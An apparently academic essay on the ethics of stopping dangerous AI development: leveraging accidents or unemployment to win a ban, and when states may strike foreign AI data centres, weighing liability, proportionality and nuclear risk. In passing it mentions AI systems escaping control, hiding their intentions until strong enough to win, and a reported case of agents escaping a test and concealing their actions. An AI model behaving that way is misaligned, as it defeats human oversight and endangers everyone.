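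They conclude that people worried about extinction should put more effort into "accident leveraging", using an accident or near miss to win support for a ban. Accidents can change policy even when the harm is small. Nobody was injured in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, but it helped turn Americans against nuclear power. Cars, however, kill more than a million people a year, and no government has banned them. An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and engineers cannot easily fix the fault.

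Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that this strategy is permissible if it makes serious accidents more likely. The victims would be certain to suffer for the sake of a ban that might never happen or might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, and a huge one might come too late. A dangerous system might also hide its intentions until it was strong enough to win, so that no accident would give warning.

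Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say in a published reply that they do not support causing accidents or, in any morally important sense, allowing them. They want people to be ready to act when one happens. This answers the objection for someone who campaigns after an accident they tried to prevent. But their original paper also suggests that supporters of the strategy may have reason to prefer after-the-fact liability to licensing, because licensing would prevent more accidents. A legislator who rejected a good licensing law for that reason would expose people to danger in order to use their suffering. That would need a lesser-evil justification, and the prospect of an accident leading to an effective worldwide ban seems much too uncertain to provide one.

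Sanders and Casar's announcement is much easier to defend. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), it cited the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and tried to hide what they were doing. The sponsors had not helped cause the attack, and it was relevant evidence that developers could lose control of their systems. But it didn't show that a ban was the mildest measure that would prevent another attack.

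Sterri and Skjelbred instead propose using unemployment to build support for a ban on advanced AI research. If AI replaced workers quickly enough, unions and small businesses around the world might unite to demand a ban, which would also protect humanity from extinction. Gradual job losses would not have the same effect, because people would find other work or blame themselves. They suggest that people who fear extinction might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose policies that would soften its effects, such as a universal basic income, because "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion".

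They admit that this is ethically dubious, but think it is better than relying on accidents, because employers may normally replace workers with machines. They overlook why the workers would suffer. An employer who automates a factory wants cheaper goods, and would be just as happy if every worker found a new job the next day. The strategy works only if many workers stay unemployed. Someone who opposes unemployment benefits in order to keep people angry is using their hardship as a means, which is harder to justify than allowing it as a side effect.

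Mass unemployment could also make AI more dangerous. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that it might leave more skilled people willing to misuse the technology, bring authoritarian governments to power or increase the risk of war. The plan would also require some campaigners to speed up automation while others organised the workers against it, and it could collapse if the public found out.

History gives little reason to expect the plan to work. Cappelen and colleagues note that the Luddites failed to stop textile machines in nineteenth-century England, and they know of no good example of labour unrest permanently ending automation in an industry. The closest example they find is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. Workers in one country also have little influence over governments elsewhere, and AI becomes harder to remove as businesses come to depend on it.

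If there were already enough reason for a ban, it would be justified even if many people voted for it mainly to protect their jobs. But their motive would affect what the law covered. A law to protect jobs might ban companies from replacing their staff with AI while leaving laboratories free to build more powerful systems. That would do much of the harm of a ban without preventing the disaster that was supposed to justify it.

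## When a state may use force against another state's AI project

A government can ban superintelligence at home and still face the same danger from a laboratory abroad. Suppose its intelligence agency learns that a foreign company is six months from finishing a system that might escape human control. The agency estimates a 5% chance that the system would kill everyone. The company hopes the system will cure diseases, and the company's government supports the work. A missile strike at night would destroy the data centre and kill about 40 guards, technicians and cleaners.

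This is the hardest case for pre-emptive action because the attacker would kill people over a project that has harmed nobody and whose staff may mean to do good. The strike would almost certainly cause the 40 deaths, to prevent a catastrophe that even the attacker considers unlikely. It would also be illegal. Under the United Nations Charter, a state acting on its own may use force only in self-defence against an armed attack, and training an AI system is not an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan notes that preventive war is uncontroversially illegal and asks whether it could still be morally justified.

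### Whether preventive war can be just

In one sense all defence is preventive, since nobody can defend themselves against harm they have already suffered. McMahan therefore doubts that an attack in progress has special moral importance beyond being good evidence of more harm to come. Even that evidence is not conclusive, because the attacker may repent or suddenly fall ill.

In McMahan's main example, you have an illness that will soon paralyse you for a time. An old enemy plans to kill you while you are helpless and has worked out the details in his diary. He has persuaded the police that you are deluded, and you cannot flee because only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill your enemy first if nothing else will save you, because he has made himself liable to be killed by planning your murder.

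He contrasts this with a five-year-old boy whose rare genes give him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. The boy has committed no crime. It might be permissible to lock him up for life, but doing so would wrong him, and society would owe him as normal and happy a life as possible in return.

Most of the people a preventive war kills are soldiers who may know nothing about their leaders' plans to attack. If those soldiers are not liable to be killed, only a lesser-evil justification could permit killing them. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan concludes that the harm averted would then have to be "near-apocalyptic in magnitude" to outweigh the certain deaths, because that harm is uncertain and the attacker must discount it.

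Human extinction is clearly bad enough, so AI could be one of the few threats that meet this standard. But the attacker still has to show that the threat is real and that the strike would reduce it.

### What happens if every state may strike first

A strike that looks justified in isolation may follow a rule that would be disastrous if states generally adopted it. Luban (2016, the Russian translation of a 2004 essay) rejects a general right to preventive war because it would make wars too frequent. He accepts a narrower right to preventive war against serious threats from rogue states. That right does not cover threats to a country's interest in a higher standard of living, or threats whose seriousness is unconnected to the target's deliberate actions.

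The last exclusion makes the data centre a difficult case. The company is building the system deliberately, but nobody there intends a catastrophe. Luban's rule might permit the strike if deliberately taking an enormous risk is enough and a government that allows such risks counts as a rogue state. If the catastrophe itself has to be deliberate, his rule does not support the strike.

Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, gives more weight to an objection based on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy. When states generally refrain from striking first, each can wait more safely, which makes it safer for its rivals to wait too. Once a state announces that it will attack threats early, its rivals have a reason to attack even earlier. Both sides may then attack in self-defence, each trying to stop the other from doing so first.

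Shue allows an exception for terrorists who are so determined to kill that nothing their opponents do will change their behaviour. An AI system that had escaped control might be equally unresponsive, but a strike on a data centre also affects a government, which could respond by hiding its next project underground, cutting short the safety tests or retaliating. Schelling's objection therefore applies to most strikes on AI projects, even if the system itself would not respond.

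The political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane try to make preventive force harder to abuse. Under their proposal in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), a state must present its evidence to the UN Security Council before attacking and agree to an impartial review afterwards. The review would also cover states that opposed the attack, and either side could face sanctions if its claims proved wrong. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures.

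The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council is very unlikely to authorise an attack on either of them. China would also have little reason to accept the verdict of a coalition of democracies. The review would be difficult too, because inspectors can look for hidden missiles after a war but might never learn whether an unfinished AI system would have killed everyone. Even so, a state that had to show its evidence would find it harder to attack merely because a rival was ahead.

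### Who in an AI project would be liable

McMahan gives three conditions under which soldiers in peacetime can be liable to preventive attack:

1. They chose to join the military, when they could foresee that this might lead to their fighting in an unjust war.
2. They would in fact fight if their government ordered them to.
3. Their government will soon give that order unless somebody prevents it.

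A schoolboy who faces conscription next year is not liable, because he has not yet chosen anything. A soldier who would refuse the order is not liable either, though an enemy could not tell him apart from the others. Good motives are not enough to exempt a soldier. McMahan thinks a soldier who joined to protect innocent people can still be liable if his government is secretly planning a war of aggression, because his choice, though reasonable on the evidence, was unjustified given the facts.

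For an AI project, the equivalent conditions are that a person chose work that might foreseeably contribute to a catastrophe, that he would go on to do the dangerous part of it, and that the project will create the danger unless somebody stops it. The comparison is imperfect because a soldier in an unjust war will kill people on purpose, while an engineer at worst risks killing them by accident, like the careful driver who loses control of her car. And if the chance of catastrophe is only 5%, the project will most likely kill nobody.

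McMahan thinks that creating a risk can sometimes be enough to justify force. If deliberating about a murder raises the chance that a man will commit it from almost nothing to 10%, McMahan sees no reason why the innocent victim should bear that risk. But deliberating about murder is blameworthy, unlike trying to cure cancer.

Political leaders would be the most able to foresee the harm if their own experts had warned them and they had ordered the company to hurry anyway. They also have the power to stop the project. A leader whose advisers had honestly reassured him would be less responsible. But responsibility alone doesn't make a leader a suitable target. McMahan observes that attacking political leaders would probably be counterproductive and would weaken the useful convention against assassination.

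Company heads usually understand the technology better than politicians do, and several have publicly warned that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. They can't plausibly call such a disaster unforeseeable, although some sincerely believe that their involvement makes it less likely. Because they can foresee the danger, they could forfeit the right to control a dangerous project. This would not justify killing them, which would be grossly wrong and also unnecessary, because the trained model and the staff would remain.

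Engineers differ widely in what they can foresee and what they intend. Someone who disables a safety test to meet a deadline knows much more about the danger than someone who designs a cooling system. A third engineer may be working to make the model safer, and a fourth may intend to resign if the tests go badly, so she would not meet the second condition. Soldiers swear to obey and face harsh penalties if they refuse, but engineers can normally leave, so an attacker has less reason to assume they would all keep working.

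Cleaners, cooks and receptionists could foresee very little, and they do the same work they would do in any other office. They are not liable to attack, and neither are the data centre's neighbours. Most of the 40 deaths would therefore need a lesser-evil justification.

The attacker could at least say that it did not intend those deaths. McMahan describes a pilot who is about to bomb soldiers on their way to a vicious siege when he learns that the soldiers have dressed a few civilian hostages in uniform. He cannot tell who the hostages are, but he does not want to kill them, so the question is whether their deaths are proportionate. Similarly, a state that bombs a data centre wants to destroy the chips, and would achieve just as much if the building were empty. It therefore has to consider attacking when fewer people are there, warning them first, or using a cyberattack.

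McMahan's closest historical example of a justified preventive attack is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which drew universal condemnation at the time. An official Iraqi newspaper had said the reactor was for use against "the Zionist enemy". Bombing the reactor once it was running would have released radioactive material, so Israel believed it had to act before then. It chose a Sunday, when the French engineers building the reactor were supposed to be away. McMahan relies partly on the belief that nobody died, but the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. His argument may still hold, but it then needs a lesser-evil justification for at least some of those deaths.

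A data centre is a less promising target than Osirak. The AI company in the example has named no enemy, and if it keeps copies of the partly trained model elsewhere, it can resume training on other chips.

### Preventing a catastrophe and preventing a rival's dominance

A state might attack an AI project to save everyone from an uncontrolled system, or to stop a rival from becoming too powerful. These aims can lead to the same air raid, but they need different justifications.

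Preventing human extinction is clearly the right type of aim to justify force. It also serves the people of the country under attack, who would otherwise die with everyone else. An attacker who sincerely wants to protect them has good reason to show their government the evidence before attacking.

Some writers think AI could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the country could get what it wanted in every area of power indefinitely. In the worst case, it might use this advantage to destroy another country's independence, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls "trampling". The paper stresses that such an advantage may be impossible, but rivals of the United States could still go to war because they feared it.

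Subjugating a country is a grave enough wrong to justify resisting it with force, but being ahead in AI is not a wrong. McMahan's discussion of battered wives helps to explain what else an attacker would need. A violent husband is holding his wife captive. He will leave for a year of military duty in two days, but she has good reason to fear that he will kill her first. Two more days of captivity would not justify killing him, but captivity also increases the threat to her life, and the two together might justify it. If his only offence were filing a false tax return, he would not be liable to be killed, because that offence has nothing to do with the danger.

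By the same reasoning, a state that used AI to sabotage its neighbour's defences would have committed an offence that made a later attack more likely. Training a better model would not be such an offence, even if it frightened the neighbour just as much.

Fear of a rival's dominance is also too broad a justification for force. If it allowed the United States to bomb a Chinese data centre, it would allow China to bomb an American one. McMahan makes a similar objection to the case for invading Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration cited Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent aggressive war and its threatening rhetoric, but critics could say the same of the United States.

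A state that attacks a foreign project while continuing a similar one of its own can't credibly claim to be protecting humanity from uncontrolled AI. It might believe that its own engineers are more careful, but the other state might believe the same about its engineers. The attacking state would have a much better case if it had already halted its own work and let foreign inspectors check that it had.

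### Protective Actions in the draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes this approach, because the states enforcing the halt would also have to obey it. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, powerful AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

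The coalition would try to bring in other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could pressure them with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. An article on "Protective Actions" covers disrupting a dangerous project by force. Such action has to be a last resort and stop once the threat ends.

Joining the agreement could affect a state's liability. McMahan argues that if Iraq had possessed banned weapons in 2003, its breach of the 1991 ceasefire would not by itself have justified a war. But the weapons would have made an unjust attack more likely, and so might have made Iraq liable to preventive action. An AI coalition member that secretly trained a forbidden system would be in a similar position.

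A country that never joined the agreement has not broken a promise. It might still be liable for exposing everyone else to an extreme risk, but the coalition would have to prove that risk instead of pointing to the agreement. Exceeding the training limit would not prove it, because the draft deliberately sets the limit low. The existing Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much computing as the limit allows. Training another model with that much computing might justify an inspection or sanctions, but it would hardly justify an air raid.

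The purpose of the force determines when it must stop. McMahan argued in 2005 that a war must end once it has achieved its just cause, so a coalition that had shut down a project could not go on to overthrow the government. Deciding when the threat has ended is harder. If the threat is one training run, it ends when the chips are gone, but if it is the country's ability to start again, it might last as long as the country's engineers live, which would permit an endless campaign. The coalition should therefore announce beforehand what the other state must do, such as surrendering certain chips and admitting inspectors.

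### Deterrence and restraint

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases its approach on threats between rival states instead of a joint halt. If one state bid for AI dominance, the others would sabotage its project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and moving to strikes on data centres if those failed. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

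If the threat worked, nobody would have to carry it out. But the trigger for acting would be much less clear than in nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is usually hard to miss, while an AI power would have to decide which training run counted as a bid for dominance. If deterrence failed, having made the threat wouldn't justify carrying it out; the state would still need evidence that the project was dangerous enough to attack.

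Patell and Guest explore how the United States could instead make its rivals less afraid. It could publicly promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its models follow. The most effective measures would make it difficult or impossible for a later government to violate a rival's sovereignty, though some depend on technology that does not yet exist.

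Promises have two weaknesses here. A state might gain so much from dominating the world that it would accept a damaged reputation. A government that means its promise today may also change its mind, or lose an election, before it has the power to break that promise. Patell and Guest reply that rivals are unlikely to be certain that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it against them. A modest reassurance might therefore be enough to prevent a war.

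These measures affect whether force is necessary, because a state that attacked before asking for such guarantees would not have tried every milder option. However, they do not reduce the risk of losing control of the AI, since a state could sincerely promise not to conquer anyone and its system could still escape.

An agreement to pause may be more realistic than advocates of force assume. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race or pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both consider the catastrophe bad enough, each is better off pausing, no matter what the other does. If they fear it somewhat less, each prefers a joint pause but worries that the other will cheat. Inspections could solve that problem, but an attack would destroy the trust that a pause requires.

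In the model, when two states are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe, both race. When one is ahead, it may pause while the other races on for a chance to overtake it. The case for force is strongest against a state that persists in racing like this, but the other state would first have to find that persuasion, sanctions and offers of shared benefits had failed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States would have no such racer to stop.

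### Adding nuclear war to the calculation

The countries most likely to build superintelligence have nuclear weapons, so an attack may endanger far more than the 40 people in the data centre. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why a government might attack anyway. Nuclear powers feel safe because they could retaliate after any attack. If superintelligence could destroy or block their missiles, a rival's project would look like a threat to their survival, and they would have to stop it before it was finished. They might expect a cyberattack or a conventional strike to lead to only a limited war, since neither side would want a nuclear one.

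That expectation could easily be wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and might tempt some states to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might think they would win. A state that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike might use them sooner, even if its fear was unfounded.

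Suppose an uncontrolled system would kill all eight billion people, and a nuclear war would kill one billion. The table shows how likely nuclear war would have to be for a strike to kill as many people as it saved, on average.

| How much the strike lowers the chance of extinction | Break-even chance of nuclear war | Break-even chance if deaths from the war count three times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 80% | 27% |
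| 1 percentage point | 8% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.8% | 0.27% |

The agency in the example estimated the risk from the foreign system at 5%, but a strike would lower the total risk by five points only if nobody ever built a similar system. If the strike delayed the project by a year, and safety research during that year cut the risk from 5% to 4%, the reduction would be one point. If another company was only months behind, the reduction might be a tenth of a point. The attacker would then need to be almost sure that the strike would not start a nuclear war, and no government can be that sure when the target is a nuclear power.

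These are also only break-even figures, and a lesser-evil justification requires more than breaking even. Someone who counts future generations would accept a higher chance of war, because survivors could rebuild after most nuclear wars but not after extinction. But the table leaves out the medicines the project might have produced and the chance that the attacked state would start again in secret with fewer precautions, both of which weaken the case for force.

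An attack is much easier to justify as proportionate if the target country has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally. Its engineers would be no more liable than those of a nuclear power, and its project might be no more dangerous. The difference is consistent with proportionality, which depends on consequences, but it would give every country with an AI industry a reason to acquire nuclear weapons.

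### Who has the authority to decide

Traditional just war theory allows only a legitimate authority to wage war. In 2005, McMahan denied that this was a basic moral condition. A resistance movement fighting a genocide, for example, does not seem to need permission from the government committing it. But he accepted that institutions have good practical reasons to restrict who may use force, and that once such institutions exist, some just causes may be open only to those with the proper authority.

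Those practical reasons are especially strong for AI. A state that wants to bomb a rival's laboratory is judging secret and highly technical evidence, and it may benefit if the rival falls behind. It should therefore submit its evidence to the Security Council or some other body that does not share its interests. If the state that owned the laboratory vetoed any action, an attack could still be morally justified, but the attacker would need a stronger case than it would with approval.

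Rejecting authority as a basic condition does not give private individuals a right to attack AI companies or the people who work for them. The victim in the diary example may kill his enemy only because McMahan has ruled out the police, escape and every other form of protection. He explains that the law forbids individuals to use preventive force partly because the police and courts are supposed to make it unnecessary. Someone who fears AI can go to legislators, regulators, courts and journalists, and failing to persuade them does not put that person in the victim's position.

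Private violence would also fail to prevent the catastrophe. If someone murdered an engineer, the company would hire another, keep more of its work secret and find it easier to dismiss its critics as dangerous.
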